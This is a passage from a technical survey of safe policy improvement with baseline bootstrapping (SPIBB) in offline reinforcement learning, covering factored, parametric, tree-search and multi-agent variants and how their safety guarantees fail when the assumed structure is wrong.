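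The test also revealed a problem that the theory doesn't account for. A hand-written rule may cover only the situations its designer expected. If a new policy leads the plant into another situation, SPIBB may have no baseline to copy. Factored SPIBB is more exposed to this problem than flat SPIBB because it can take untried actions, which can lead to states the rule doesn't cover.

Choosing the variables was also difficult. A good policy may not need the time since the last launch, but the existing rule depends on it. SPIBB can copy the rule only if the state includes this variable, which makes the state space much larger. Simão recommends that operators describe their process as a Markov decision process early on and write the first policy in terms of its states. He also advises those who plan to use offline learning to choose a baseline that visits a wider range of situations.

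## What if different states share the same unknown probabilities?

Factored SPIBB needs less data when one variable behaves the same way in many joint states. Another kind of repetition occurs when one unknown probability governs what happens in many states. A robot on an icy floor may slip equally often wherever it stands, and a worn part may fail equally often in every configuration of a machine. Gopalan and Mannor (2014) pointed out in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* that one observed transition in such an environment also gives information about transitions the agent has never observed.

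Gopalan and Mannor studied shared probabilities for agents that can explore. Engelen and colleagues apply the idea to a fixed batch of data in an algorithm called parametric SPIBB. They also propose two ways to delete useless actions before looking at any data.

### Parametric models

In a parametric Markov decision process, each transition probability is a polynomial over unknown parameters instead of a number. Choosing a value for every parameter turns the model into an ordinary Markov decision process. The choice is valid if the probabilities for each state-action pair add up to 1 and every transition in the model has a probability above zero. The expert who writes the model therefore has to know which next states are possible and which transitions depend on the same parameters, but doesn't need to know the parameters' values.

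Engelen and colleagues' version of the 25-square grid has a single unknown parameter p, which is the same everywhere on the grid. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability p and in each of the other three directions with probability (1−p)/3.

### Pooling the samples

A state-action pair's label is the set of polynomials on its transitions. Two pairs with the same label have the same transition probabilities for any parameter values, even though they lead to different states. In the grid, moving right from one cell and moving up from another have the same label. Parametric SPIBB combines the samples from all pairs that share a label, a technique known as parameter tying.

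To combine them, the algorithm matches the outcomes of one pair to those of another by their polynomials. The match is ambiguous when two outcomes of the same pair have the same polynomial, as the three accidental directions do. Engelen and colleagues solve this with an intermediate state. The agent first slips with probability 1−p, and a slip then leads to one of the three cells with equal probability, so the algorithm only has to estimate how often the agent slips.

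The pooled count of a pair (s,a) is

N(s,a) = Σ n(q,b), summed over all pairs (q,b) with the same label as (s,a).

The pooled estimate is

P̂(s'|s,a) = Σ n(q,b,q') / N(s,a),

where the sum covers the same pairs (q,b), and q' is the next state that has the same polynomial as s'. The algorithm bootstraps (s,a) if N(s,a) is below the count threshold m. Everything else is the same as in flat SPIBB.

Suppose that the batch contains 80 samples of moving right from each of three cells, and that the threshold is 200:

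| Cell | Samples | Moved right | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 66 | 0.825 |
| B | 80 | 54 | 0.675 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 240 | 180 | 0.75 |

Flat SPIBB bootstraps all three pairs because 80 is less than 200. Parametric SPIBB bootstraps none of them. Its estimate is also more accurate. If the true p is 0.75, the standard error is 0.028 with 240 samples, compared with 0.048 with 80. (If the floor were really icier at cell B, pooling would instead introduce an error that more data would not remove.)

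A fourth cell where the baseline never moved right would also have a pooled count of 240. Parametric SPIBB, like factored SPIBB, can therefore change a deterministic baseline. In the full grid, nearly all of the 100 state-action pairs share one label, so the pooled count is close to the total number of recorded steps. The algorithm copies the baseline for nearly all pairs until the batch reaches about 200 steps, then for very few.

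The theory would also allow a lower threshold. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) note in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* that tying means the failure probability δ has to be divided among fewer estimates. If every pair in the grid had the same label, only one yes/no probability would need to be estimated. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the original flat threshold would fall from about 25 to 4.4, making the threshold less than a fifth as high. Engelen and colleagues leave the threshold as it was, so their method benefits only from the larger counts.

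### Whole distributions instead of single variables

Factored SPIBB pools samples one variable at a time, while parametric SPIBB pools them for the distribution over the whole next state. Parametric SPIBB therefore doesn't have to combine the errors of several factors, so its threshold doesn't include the multiplier |X|². But it can pool two state-action pairs only if they match in every outcome.

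Suppose that the eight computers in the ring are all of the same make and fail with the same unknown probabilities. Factored SPIBB can ignore machine 5 when it predicts machine 1, but parametric SPIBB cannot, because machine 5 is part of the next state and its condition changes the polynomials. However, parametric SPIBB can pool a state in which only machine 1 is down with one in which only machine 2 is down, if the administrator reboots the broken machine in both. Simão and Spaan's factored algorithm does not use this symmetry, because it keeps separate counts for each machine.

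A method that used both kinds of structure could leave far fewer distributions to estimate than a method that used only one. A machine's next condition would depend only on its present condition, the number of its neighbours that are down (0, 1 or 2) and whether the administrator reboots it. The whole network would then need 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 distributions, compared with 576 transition components in the factored model. Engelen and colleagues suggest combining their method with structure learning but have not tested this.

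### What exact matching leaves unused

Parametric SPIBB only checks whether labels are identical, so it ignores other relations between them. In a corner of the grid, for example, two directions are blocked. If the agent tries to move into one wall, it stays in place if it moves as intended or slips toward the other wall. The probability of staying is p + (1−p)/3, or (1+2p)/3. Samples from the corner therefore contain information about p, but the algorithm doesn't pool them with samples from open cells because the labels differ.

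Even two transitions with the same polynomial remain separate if the rest of their labels differ. Suppose action a succeeds with probability x and otherwise fails, and action c succeeds with probability y and otherwise fails. Action b has three outcomes, with probabilities x, y and 1−x−y. If we estimated x as 0.7 from the samples of a, and y as 0.6 from the samples of c, the third outcome of b would have a probability of −0.3. Engelen and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they require the whole label to match.

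Schnitzer and colleagues do use such relations. After tying, they compute a confidence interval for each distinct expression and keep only the parameter values that fit all the intervals. In their main example, a controller communicates with a Mars rover over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance of successful communication at each position is a known weighted combination of the channels' unknown reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂.

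With invented numbers, suppose that the data give these intervals for two positions:

- 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ is between 0.6 and 0.7.
- 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ is between 0.7 and 0.8.

At a third position, which the rover has never visited, the chance is 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂. This equals twice the first expression minus the second, so it must lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Tying alone gives no information about the third position, because no visited position has the same expression.

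The difference can be large in practice. The smallest version of Schnitzer and colleagues' rover benchmark has about a million transitions, which use 643 different expressions in only six parameters, so tying still leaves 643 quantities to estimate separately. However, planning for the worst case is NP-hard in general when the same parameter values must apply everywhere, so they use approximations that leave some of the information unused. They also look for the policy with the best guaranteed value rather than an improvement over a baseline.

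### Deleting actions without data

Engelen and colleagues' second method, game-based pruning, deletes actions that no optimal policy would take. It needs only the rewards, the discount factor and a list of the possible next states for each action. It models chance as a player in a game that either works against the agent or helps it.

If chance always works against the agent, the best value that the agent can guarantee from state s is

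aVal(s) = max_a min_s' [ R(s,a) + γ aVal(s') ].

If chance always helps, the best value it can hope for is

cVal(s) = max_a max_s' [ R(s,a) + γ cVal(s') ].

The minimum and maximum over s' cover all next states that are possible after action a. The true optimal value of s lies between aVal(s) and cVal(s), whatever the parameters are. The method can therefore delete action a in state s if even its best case is below what the agent can guarantee there:

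max_s' [ R(s,a) + γ cVal(s') ] < aVal(s).

For example, a robot with γ = 0.9 has to choose between three routes:

| Route | Reward now | Value of what follows | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1 | 10, with no chance involved | 10 | 10 |
| Stairs | 0 | 8 or 2 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Lift | 0 | 20 or 0 | 0 | 18 |

The robot can guarantee a value of 10 by taking the corridor. The stairs are worth at most 7.2, so the method deletes them. It keeps the lift because the lift might be worth up to 18 if it usually works.

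The method can also delete an action whose best case exactly equals the guaranteed value if some policy keeps that guarantee and is certain to get a better outcome than the worst case at some point. That policy's expected value is strictly above the guarantee, so it beats the action.

The theorem behind pruning shows that an optimal policy never takes a deleted action, but deleting that action can still make the baseline worse. Suppose the baseline takes the stairs 90% of the time and the lift 10% of the time, and never takes the corridor. If a program deletes the stairs and rescales the remaining probabilities, the robot always takes the lift. If the lift almost never works, the new policy is worth close to zero, while the baseline may have been worth about 6. SPIBB cannot correct this, because the corridor has no samples and keeps its baseline probability of zero. Moving the stairs' probability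 to the corridor would avoid the problem in this case.

### Pruning with a solver

Game-based pruning cannot compare two actions that have the same best and worst cases. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability p, and another reaches it only if two independent events, each with probability p, both happen. Both actions succeed in the best case and fail in the worst case. But the second action succeeds with probability p², which is less than p for every p between 0 and 1, so an optimal policy would never choose it.

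Engelen and colleagues' third method uses the polynomials themselves. It writes the equations for the values of all states as constraints on the unknown parameters and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The solver checks whether any valid parameter values make the action as good as the best alternative. If none do, the method can delete the action.

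They tried this on one state-action pair of the 25-square grid, using two solvers with default settings. Z3 took 6 hours to establish that the pair could not be pruned, and cvc5 reached the 12-hour limit without an answer. At 6 hours each, the grid's 100 pairs would take Z3 25 days. The number of constraints grows with the square of the model's size, so larger environments would be much harder. Engelen and colleagues conclude that the method is infeasible for now, though they think a better encoding could help.

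### Five environments

They tested parametric SPIBB and game-based pruning on five environments with a threshold of 200, and also tried 1,000 in Rock-Paper-Scissors. They made the baseline for each environment by taking an optimal policy and moving some of its probability to the other actions.

| Environment | States | Actions | Parameters | Baseline's probability of the optimal action | Gain from pooling | Gain from pruning |
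|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | more than 100-fold | none |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | some | none |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 | none | about 100-fold |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 9 | 0.95 | more than 100-fold | none |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 300 | 0.95 | some | about 100-fold |

The gains are in data efficiency, so a 100-fold gain means the method reached similar performance with a hundredth of the data. Pooling and pruning together did best in Taxi, the only environment where both had an effect.

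The gains from pooling are about as large as we would expect from the labels. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the agent plays 20 rounds against an opponent whose choice depends only on the agent's previous move. Apart from the opening round, the 3,963 state-action pairs therefore have only three labels, one for each previous move. If the agent uses all three moves equally often, each label has 200 samples after a little over 30 games. Flat SPIBB needs 200 samples for each combination of round, score and previous move.

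Pruning helps only where chance has little influence. In Gridworld, the agent can slip in any direction at every step, and the only reward is at the goal. The agent might never reach the goal, so its guaranteed value is zero. It might also reach the goal after any first move, so every action has a positive best case and the method deletes nothing. In Taxi, all 300 parameters concern the starting situation. Little is random after that, so the best and worst cases are similar and pruning is nearly the same as ordinary planning in a known model.

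The choice of baselines also suited pruning. In Taxi and Pac-Man, the baseline already took the optimal action 95% of the time, so the only room for improvement was removing its random mistakes. Pruning does this immediately by deleting bad actions, and most of the freed probability can go to the optimal action. A baseline like the one that preferred the stairs would be a harder test.

### One error in many places

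Engelen and colleagues ran each experiment with 1,024 random seeds. They report mean performance over all runs, the worst 10%, and the worst 1% (about ten runs). In Taxi, Resource Gathering and Rock-Paper-Scissors, some of the new policies were worse than the baseline, and the losses in these runs were larger with parametric SPIBB than with flat SPIBB. They attribute the larger losses to wrong pooled estimates, each of which affects many state-action pairs at once.

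Rock-Paper-Scissors shows how this happens. After the agent plays rock, the opponent plays paper with probability 0.4, and rock and scissors with probability 0.3 each. Scissors is the best reply because it earns 0.1 points per round on average, while paper earns nothing and rock loses 0.1. If we consider only the next round, an estimate from 200 samples makes a wrong reply look best about 17% of the time. The new policy then makes the same mistake every time the agent has just played rock, whatever the score.

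With a pooled estimate, one run in six has the wrong reply in every state, and the other runs don't have this mistake at all. If each state instead had an independent estimate of the same quality, then in almost every run about a sixth of the states would have the wrong reply. The average loss would be about the same, but the runs would differ much less. Flat SPIBB also avoids many of these losses because it changes less of the baseline. On a batch with 200 samples per label, it would still copy the baseline almost everywhere.

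(In Taxi, it is less clear which shared estimate caused the losses, since the parameters concern only the start.)

Engelen and colleagues give two reasons not to worry about these losses. The first is that a higher threshold reduces them. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, raising it from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the losses and kept most of the reduction in data needed. This agrees with the calculation above, because with 1,000 samples the chance of favouring the wrong reply falls from 17% to about 1%. Laroche and colleagues had already observed that the threshold must be large enough to ensure safety and small enough to allow improvement. Pooling makes this easier because counts reach a high threshold with less data. But the operator still has to choose the threshold without being able to test it, and a value of 200 was enough in some environments and too low in others.

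The other reason, that all observed losses were within the admissible loss ζ, is much weaker evidence. With δ = 0.05, ζ is about 41.36 in Rock-Paper-Scissors at a threshold of 200. A game of 20 rounds ends with a score between −20 and 20, so no policy could lose more than 40 points relative to another. At a threshold of 1,000, ζ is 19.09, but every move against this opponent earns between −0.1 and 0.1 points per round on average, so the best and worst policies differ by only about 4 points over a game.

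In Taxi, ζ is about 2,895. At a threshold of 200, the error term in the bound is about 1.6V_max/(1−γ). For any discount factor above roughly 0.6, ζ exceeds 2V_max, the most any policy can lose, even after subtracting the largest possible estimated improvement. A policy that only collected penalties would therefore also have stayed within ζ.

### "Equally well or better"

Engelen and colleagues write that parametric SPIBB is "guaranteed to perform equally well or better compared to standard SPIBB". They argue that SPIBB's correctness proof still applies because pooling only merges identical experiments, and that parametric SPIBB bootstraps only state-action pairs that standard SPIBB would also bootstrap.

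The claim is false if it is about the resulting policies, as the paper's own worst runs show. Suppose the baseline is already optimal and the batch is too small for flat SPIBB to change anything. Flat SPIBB then returns the optimal policy, but parametric SPIBB may have enough pooled samples to change it, and any change that affects performance makes it worse. The claim doesn't hold on average either, since in this case parametric SPIBB can never do better and will sometimes do worse. If the labels are right, pooling does ensure that the one-step estimates meet the same accuracy requirement for at least as many state-action pairs as without pooling.

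This is not quite enough for the safety proof, because parametric SPIBB has the same gap as factored SPIBB. A state-action pair that passes the threshold only because of samples from other states may have no recorded run of its long action.

With a small change, the pump example still goes wrong. Suppose pump 3 starts with an unknown probability x, regardless of the other pumps, and with all three running, the pipe bursts at each step with an unknown probability y. The batch contains many samples of starting pump 3 with one other pump on, which give a good estimate of x, so Parametric SPIBB can start it when both others are on. The batch has no samples of all three running, so there is no estimate of y. As before, M̂ contains no further cost after that point, and the new policy starts the third pump. Game-based pruning would not delete the action, because in the best case the pipe never bursts.

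## What if there are too many states or agents to enumerate?

Safe policy improvement requires recorded data to estimate the environment and computation to find a good policy in the estimated model M̂. Factored Π_b-SPIBB greatly reduces the amount of data required, but it still plans state by state, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

In a SysAdmin ring of 13 machines, for example, the algorithm has to estimate 13 × 14 × 8 = 1,456 transition components. If the data are evenly spread, 28 trajectories of 40 steps give each component an average of 10 samples. But the algorithm plans with a flat transition table, which has 940 million entries for 8,192 states and 14 actions, and each additional machine makes the table more than four times as large.

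### Planning from the current state

An agent needs to choose actions only in the states it actually reaches, which in a run of 40 steps is at most 40 of the 8,192. Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, therefore plan while the agent is running, one state at a time. Their algorithm, MCTS-SPIBB, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from the Go program AlphaGo:

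1. Start from the agent's current state and simulate a run in M̂, drawing each next state from the estimated probabilities.
2. Keep a tree of the states that earlier simulations reached. When a run reaches a new state, add it to the tree and finish the run with a simple default policy.
3. For each action that the run took inside the tree, update the average of the rewards that followed it.
4. After a fixed number of simulations, choose an action using these averages and carry it out in the real environment. Then start again from the next state.

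Inside the tree, ordinary tree search takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + 2C √( ln t(s) / t(s,a) ),

where Q(s,a) is the average reward so far, t(s) and t(s,a) count the simulated visits to the state and the uses of the action there, and C is a constant. The square root is large for actions that the search has seldom tried, so it keeps returning to them in case their early results were unlucky.

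SPIBB's constraint does not fit this rule directly, because it fixes the probabilities of some actions regardless of their values. Castellini and colleagues solve this with a random draw at every simulated step. They add up the baseline's probabilities for the bootstrapped actions in the state. The simulation takes a bootstrapped action with that total probability, choosing among them in proportion to the baseline's probabilities. Otherwise, it applies the formula above to the well-sampled actions only. The default policy makes the same draw but chooses among well-sampled actions at random.

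Laroche and colleagues' example with four actions shows why the constraint must also apply inside the simulations. Actions a₁ and a₄ have too few samples, so the search must take them with the baseline's probabilities, 0.1 and 0.2. In 10,000 simulated visits, it takes a₁ about 1,000 times and a₄ about 2,000 times. It divides the other 7,000 between a₂ and a₃, and soon takes a₃ almost every time. The state's average value approaches 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3. Ordinary tree search would settle on a₄ and value the state at 4. Earlier actions that lead to this state would then look better than they are, because the real policy can take a₄ only 20% of the time.

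### What the guarantee covers when the search stops early

Castellini and colleagues prove that as the number of simulations grows, the estimated value of the current state converges to its value under flat SPIBB's policy. For a fixed search depth and number of actions, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln k)/k, where k is the number of simulations. In the limit, MCTS-SPIBB has the same safety guarantee as flat SPIBB. The proof does not establish how many simulations are enough in a particular environment.

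Part of the guarantee holds however many simulations the algorithm runs. The algorithm copies the baseline's probabilities for bootstrapped actions exactly, so even a poor search produces a policy in Π_b. Laroche and colleagues' bound applies to every policy in that set, so the admissible loss ζ is still the error term 4εV_max/(1−γ) minus the estimated improvement.

With exact planning, the estimated improvement cannot be negative, because SPIBB optimizes over a set of policies that includes the baseline. A short search can make this estimate negative by choosing a well-sampled action that is worse than the baseline's usual choice. If the search always chooses an action within κ of the best permitted one, the resulting policy's value in M̂ is at most κ/(1−γ) below that of SPIBB's policy, and ζ grows by the same amount.

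An operator could measure this improvement before deployment by running both the search and the baseline in M̂. This needs no additional data, but it can be slow. In Castellini and colleagues' larger tests, a search of 4,000 simulations took about 12 seconds per step. At that speed, a thousand runs of 15 steps would take about 50 hours on one computer.

### More machines, but few well-sampled actions

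In tests on small grids and a SysAdmin ring of 7 machines, the difference between MCTS-SPIBB and flat SPIBB approached zero as the number of simulations rose from 100 to 10,000. Neither method fell below the baseline, even in the worst 15% of results. Castellini and colleagues used 20 batches of each size, so the worst-15% average covers only three policies.

They then increased the number of machines. On their laptop, flat SPIBB stopped working above 10 machines when it solved the value equations exactly, and above 12 when it updated the values step by step. MCTS-SPIBB, which doesn't require a factored model, value function or reward, improved on the baseline with 13, 20 and 35 machines. It also ran on a 70-by-70 version of WetChicken, where a boat tries to stay near a waterfall without going over it. The other methods ran out of memory on grids larger than 60 by 60.

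But MCTS-SPIBB counts samples for each joint state, as flat SPIBB does, so it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed. The table shows how the share of well-sampled actions fell in the SysAdmin tests, which used 5,000 trajectories and a count threshold of only 5. The last column is the share multiplied by the number of actions.

| Machines | Joint states | Share of actions with enough samples | Average number per state |
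|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 98% | 4.9 of 5 |
| 7 | 128 | 49% | 3.9 of 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 18% | 2.0 of 11 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 8.5% | 1.2 of 14 |
| 20 | 1 million | 6.1% | 1.3 of 21 |
| 35 | 34 billion | 4% | 1.4 of 36 |

(The shares for the largest networks must be averages over states that occur in the batch. Covering 4% of all state-action pairs with 35 machines would take about 250 billion samples.)

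SPIBB cannot change the policy in a state with only one well-sampled action, because that action can only receive the probability the baseline already gave it. With 13 or more machines, many states must be like this. The improvements at that size probably come from a few common states near the start of each run.

### Teams of agents

Tree search avoids listing the states, but it still has to try the actions. This becomes a problem when one controller directs a team and has to choose a joint action, which is one action for each agent. Ten agents with 5 actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, so trying each one once in the current state would take about 9.8 million simulations.

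Two agents have only 25 combinations. Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs*, use this to extend MCTS-SPIBB to teams. They connect agents in a coordination graph, with an edge between any two agents whose actions affect each other's rewards, and split the value of a joint action into small parts:

Q(a) = Σ Q_i(a_i) + Σ Q_ij(a_i, a_j).

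The first sum has a term for each agent, and the second has one for each edge. If the ten agents form a ring, there are 10 × 5 + 10 × 25 = 300 values to estimate. Each simulation updates a value for every agent and every edge, so 100 simulations give an average of 20 samples for each agent's action and 4 for each pair of actions by neighbouring agents. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (Amato and Oliehoek, 2014) had already combined split values with simulation-based planning, for teams that cannot observe the whole state.

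The controller now needs the joint action with the highest total, and it has to find it without checking all 9.8 million. Bianchi and colleagues use two methods:

- Variable elimination removes one agent at a time. For every combination of its neighbours' actions, the method records the removed agent's best reply and the resulting value. When one agent is left, it takes its best action, and the recorded replies determine the rest. The result is always optimal, but the tables can become very large in a densely connected graph.
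- Max-Plus lets neighbours exchange messages. Agent i sends agent j a number for each action that j could take, which is the best total that i and the agents behind it could reach in that case:

μ_ij(a_j) = max over a_i of [ Q_i(a_i) + Q_ij(a_i, a_j) + Σ μ_li(a_i) ],

where the sum covers i's other neighbours l. After several rounds, each agent takes the action with the highest sum of its own value and the messages it has received. Max-Plus is much cheaper for dense graphs, but is certain to find the best joint action only if the graph has no cycles.

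### Bootstrapping a joint action

MCTS-SPIBB adds up the baseline's probabilities for all bootstrapped actions, which would be impractical with millions of joint actions. The team version instead draws one joint action from the baseline. The controller takes that joint action if it is bootstrapped and otherwise replaces it with the best well-sampled joint action it can find. Each bootstrapped joint action therefore keeps exactly its baseline probability, and the controller never has to list them all.

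A joint action counts as well sampled if every factor has enough samples, as in Factored Π_b-SPIBB. If an agent does not affect a factor, Bianchi and colleagues also use the dependency function to pool that factor's samples across the agent's actions.

When the controller searches for a replacement, each agent has a list of permitted actions so that the search doesn't combine local actions into a bootstrapped joint action. The published pseudocode permits a local action only if every joint action containing it is well sampled. Taken literally, this would make the search useless, because one poorly sampled action of one agent would empty every other agent's list. Bianchi and colleagues' diagram shows a more sensible rule, in which an agent's list contains the actions with enough samples for its own factor.

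The rule in the diagram works if each factor depends on one agent's action, but two robots might be able to push the same crate. The batch may contain many samples of each robot pushing alone and none of them pushing together. Lists that permit each robot to push would then permit them to push together, which is a bootstrapped joint action. If the robots share an edge, the controller could exclude that combination from their table of 25 instead of removing "push" from either list.

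### Which parts of the guarantee survive for teams

Bianchi and colleagues' theorem has the same admissible loss as the one for Factored Π_b-SPIBB, but it also assumes that the number of simulations grows without limit and that the method for choosing joint actions finds the best one. It further assumes that the value splits along the edges of the graph, and that the search explores well enough when it calculates the exploration bonus separately for each agent. Bianchi and colleagues describe this last assumption as an open problem, supported so far only by experiments.

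The split requires a separate reward for each agent, and is rarely exact because effects spread beyond immediate neighbours over time. The algorithm also distorts the total by adding both agents' rewards to the value of their edge, so it counts an agent with many neighbours more often. In a star of 16 machines, the total counts the central machine's reward 16 times and each of the others' twice. An inexact split can therefore favour the wrong joint action, even with unlimited simulations.

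As long as every replacement is well sampled, these planning errors don't change the probabilities of bootstrapped joint actions. The controller's policy therefore stays in Π_b, and the same bound on its loss applies, subject to the gap in the factored proof for rarely tried actions. Since the split values may be wrong, the operator should estimate the improvement by simulating whole runs in M̂ and adding up the rewards.

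### Results for networks and drones

Bianchi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a version of SysAdmin in which each agent looks after one machine in a ring of 4 to 32. Each machine has nine possible conditions and each agent has two actions, so 32 agents have about 10³⁰ joint states and 4.3 billion joint actions. With 8 agents, the average return was about 12 for the baseline, 13 for MCTS-SPIBB, and 22 for the team version, which used a tenth as many simulations as MCTS-SPIBB. With 24 and 32 agents, only the Max-Plus version improved on the baseline.

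Variable elimination was already too slow with 16 agents. Bianchi and colleagues attribute this to its exponential complexity, but the implementation is a more likely cause. Removing an agent from a ring leaves a table over its two neighbours, so if each agent has two actions, there are only 2³ = 8 combinations to compare.

They also compared the algorithm with the same tree search without bootstrapping, on 16 machines connected in a star. A star has no cycles, so Max-Plus can find the joint action with the highest total. The baseline's average return was 21.2.

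| Trajectories in the batch | Without bootstrapping | With bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.2 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 21.7 | 23.0 |
| 10,000 | 38.9 | 37.1 |

As in the Taxi experiment, bootstrapping helped when data were scarce and slightly limited the improvement when they were plentiful.

The other test was a delivery problem in which drones, each with 10 actions, fly to target regions and must avoid collisions. The average return rose from 458 to 656 with 8 drones and from 454 to 748 with 16, which have 10¹⁶ joint actions. The coordination graph changes as the drones move and often contains cycles, so Max-Plus has no guarantee here. The discount factor was 1, which makes the error term 4εV_max/(1−γ) infinite, so the theorem does not cover these results.

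The evidence of safety is weaker than the evidence of improvement. In SysAdmin, Bianchi and colleagues report averages over 100 runs for each batch size, but they don't mention repeating the experiment with new batches. Without that repetition, the test measures how much a policy's returns vary between runs, not how much policies learned from different batches vary, which is what the safety criterion concerns. With 50 trajectories of drone data, the new policy's return was 412, which they call similar to the baseline's, but the baseline averaged 458 in their other test with 8 drones. Either the new policy was worse than the baseline, or the averages vary by about 10% between tests.

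### Later work

*Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025), by most of the same researchers, adds SDP-SPIBB, a scalable dynamic programming algorithm that plans without simulations. It updates values only for state-action pairs that the batch covers, so a batch of 100,000 steps requires updating at most 100,000 different pairs, however many states the environment has.

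In *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Single and Multi-Agent Systems*, Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli (2025) compared all three algorithms on the ring of 8 machines, this time giving MCTS-SPIBB 10,000 simulations. MCTS-SPIBB and SDP-SPIBB both reached about 15, compared with 13 for the baseline and 22 for the team version. These two flat algorithms plan in very different ways but performed about equally well, so the remaining gap to the team version is probably due to their flat counts and not to poor planning. With 24 or more agents, both flat algorithms failed because there were too many joint actions.

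These methods assume that the agents share a goal. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) applies bootstrapping to games in which each player has its own goal. The algorithm builds a set of policies for each player by repeatedly computing a new response to the other players' current strategies. The player's current strategy is the baseline, and the new policy copies it wherever the shared batch has too few samples. Each player chooses only its own action, so the algorithm doesn't have to search over joint actions. But the guarantee of doing no worse than before, up to estimation error, holds only while the opponents keep their current strategies. If an opponent picks one of several policies at the start of each game, the player also can't see which one, so the game is no longer a Markov decision process from the player's point of view.

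## What happens to the guarantee when the assumed structure is wrong?

Factored and parametric SPIBB need less data because they treat samples from different states as draws from the same distribution. An expert or a learning algorithm has to decide which samples share a distribution, and may get it wrong.

The safety theorem of Simão and Spaan assumes that the dependency function is correct and that the factors' next values are independent of one another given the current state and action. If either assumption is false, the theorem gives no bound on the loss. The failure probability δ accounts only for unlucky batches, not for a wrong structure, which can lead to a bad policy from almost every batch.

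### A superfluous parent

Listing a parent that has no influence is the only mistake that leaves the theorem valid. The product form is still correct, but the samples are divided among more cases. In the SysAdmin ring of 8 machines, with ε = 0.1 and evenly spread data, the published thresholds require about 10 million transitions to cover every component. If the expert lists one extra parent for a single machine, the number of parent settings for that machine doubles, which raises the total to about 20 million. The other seven machines need hardly any more data than before, but a state-action pair remains bootstrapped until every factor passes its threshold.

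An unnecessary parent can even make the algorithm safer. In the pump example, the known-structure algorithm combined data from runs with only pump 1 on and runs with only pump 2 on. If the expert had listed pump 1 as a parent of pump 2, the algorithm would have found no samples of "start" with both pumps on, so it would have copied the baseline and the pipe would have stayed intact.

### A missing parent

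Suppose a factory machine is either sound or worn and can run fast or slowly. A fast job fails with probability 0.05 if the machine is sound and 0.9 if it is worn. A successful fast job earns 10, a failed one loses 50, and a slow job always earns 3. The expert forgets to list wear as a parent of the job's outcome, although the batch records it.

The baseline ran the machine fast 990 times when it was sound and 10 times when it was worn. The model without wear pools these 1,000 runs and expects a failure rate of

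(990 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.0585.

It therefore values running fast at 0.9415 × 10 − 0.0585 × 50 = 6.49, whatever the machine's condition.

| Machine | Fast runs | True failure rate | True value of running fast | Value in M̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 990 | 0.05 | 7 | 6.49 |
| Worn | 10 | 0.9 | −44 | 6.49 |

With a count threshold of 20, flat SPIBB bootstraps running fast on a worn machine because it has only 10 samples. Factored SPIBB has 1,000 samples for the same decision, so it can change the policy, and it runs the machine fast all the time.

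Suppose the batch also contains 10 slow runs on the sound machine and 990 on the worn one, and the machine is worn half the time regardless of its speed. The baseline earns about 4.7 per job. Flat SPIBB returns the baseline because the rare choice in each condition has too few samples. Factored SPIBB returns a policy with estimated earnings of 6.49 per job, but that policy actually loses 18.5 per job.

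This would happen with almost every batch. Running slowly looks better only if the estimated failure rate exceeds 0.117, which is nearly eight standard errors above 0.0585.

More data from the same baseline does not help factored SPIBB. With 100 times as much data, flat SPIBB has 1,000 samples of running fast on a worn machine. It learns to run slowly when the machine is worn and fast otherwise, and earns 5 per job. Factored SPIBB still estimates a failure rate of 0.0585, but with a much smaller margin of error. As the batch grows further, ε can approach zero, and the theorem, if it applied, would guarantee nearly all of the expected improvement of 1.7 per job.

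The damage is so large because the baseline rarely ran the machine fast when doing so was dangerous. If it had run the machine fast equally often in both conditions, the pooled failure rate would have been 0.475. The algorithm would then have judged running fast to be too risky and always run the machine slowly, earning a safe 3 per job. A sensible baseline avoids dangerous combinations of condition and action, so those combinations contribute few samples to the pool and hardly affect the estimate.

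In general, suppose a missing parent has two values whose true outcome distributions differ by an L1 distance of D. If a share w of the pooled samples comes from one value, the estimate for that value has an error of (1−w)D even with unlimited data. Here D = 1.7, so the error is 0.017 for the sound machine and 1.683 for the worn one. The error is largest in the rarest cases, which flat SPIBB would protect by copying the baseline.

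Flat SPIBB is safer here only because the batch records wear. If it did not, both algorithms would pool the same 1,000 runs and make the same mistake.

### Correlated next values

The parents can all be correct and the model still wrong, if factors change together for a reason outside the present state. Suppose that two parts share a power supply and always fail together, with probability 0.1. A factored model can learn each part's failure rate perfectly, but it multiplies the two as if the failures were independent:

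| Next state | True probability | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Only the first fails | 0 | 0.09 |
| Only the second fails | 0 | 0.09 |
| Both fail | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The L1 error is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.36. With eight parts that always fail together, it would be 1.14.

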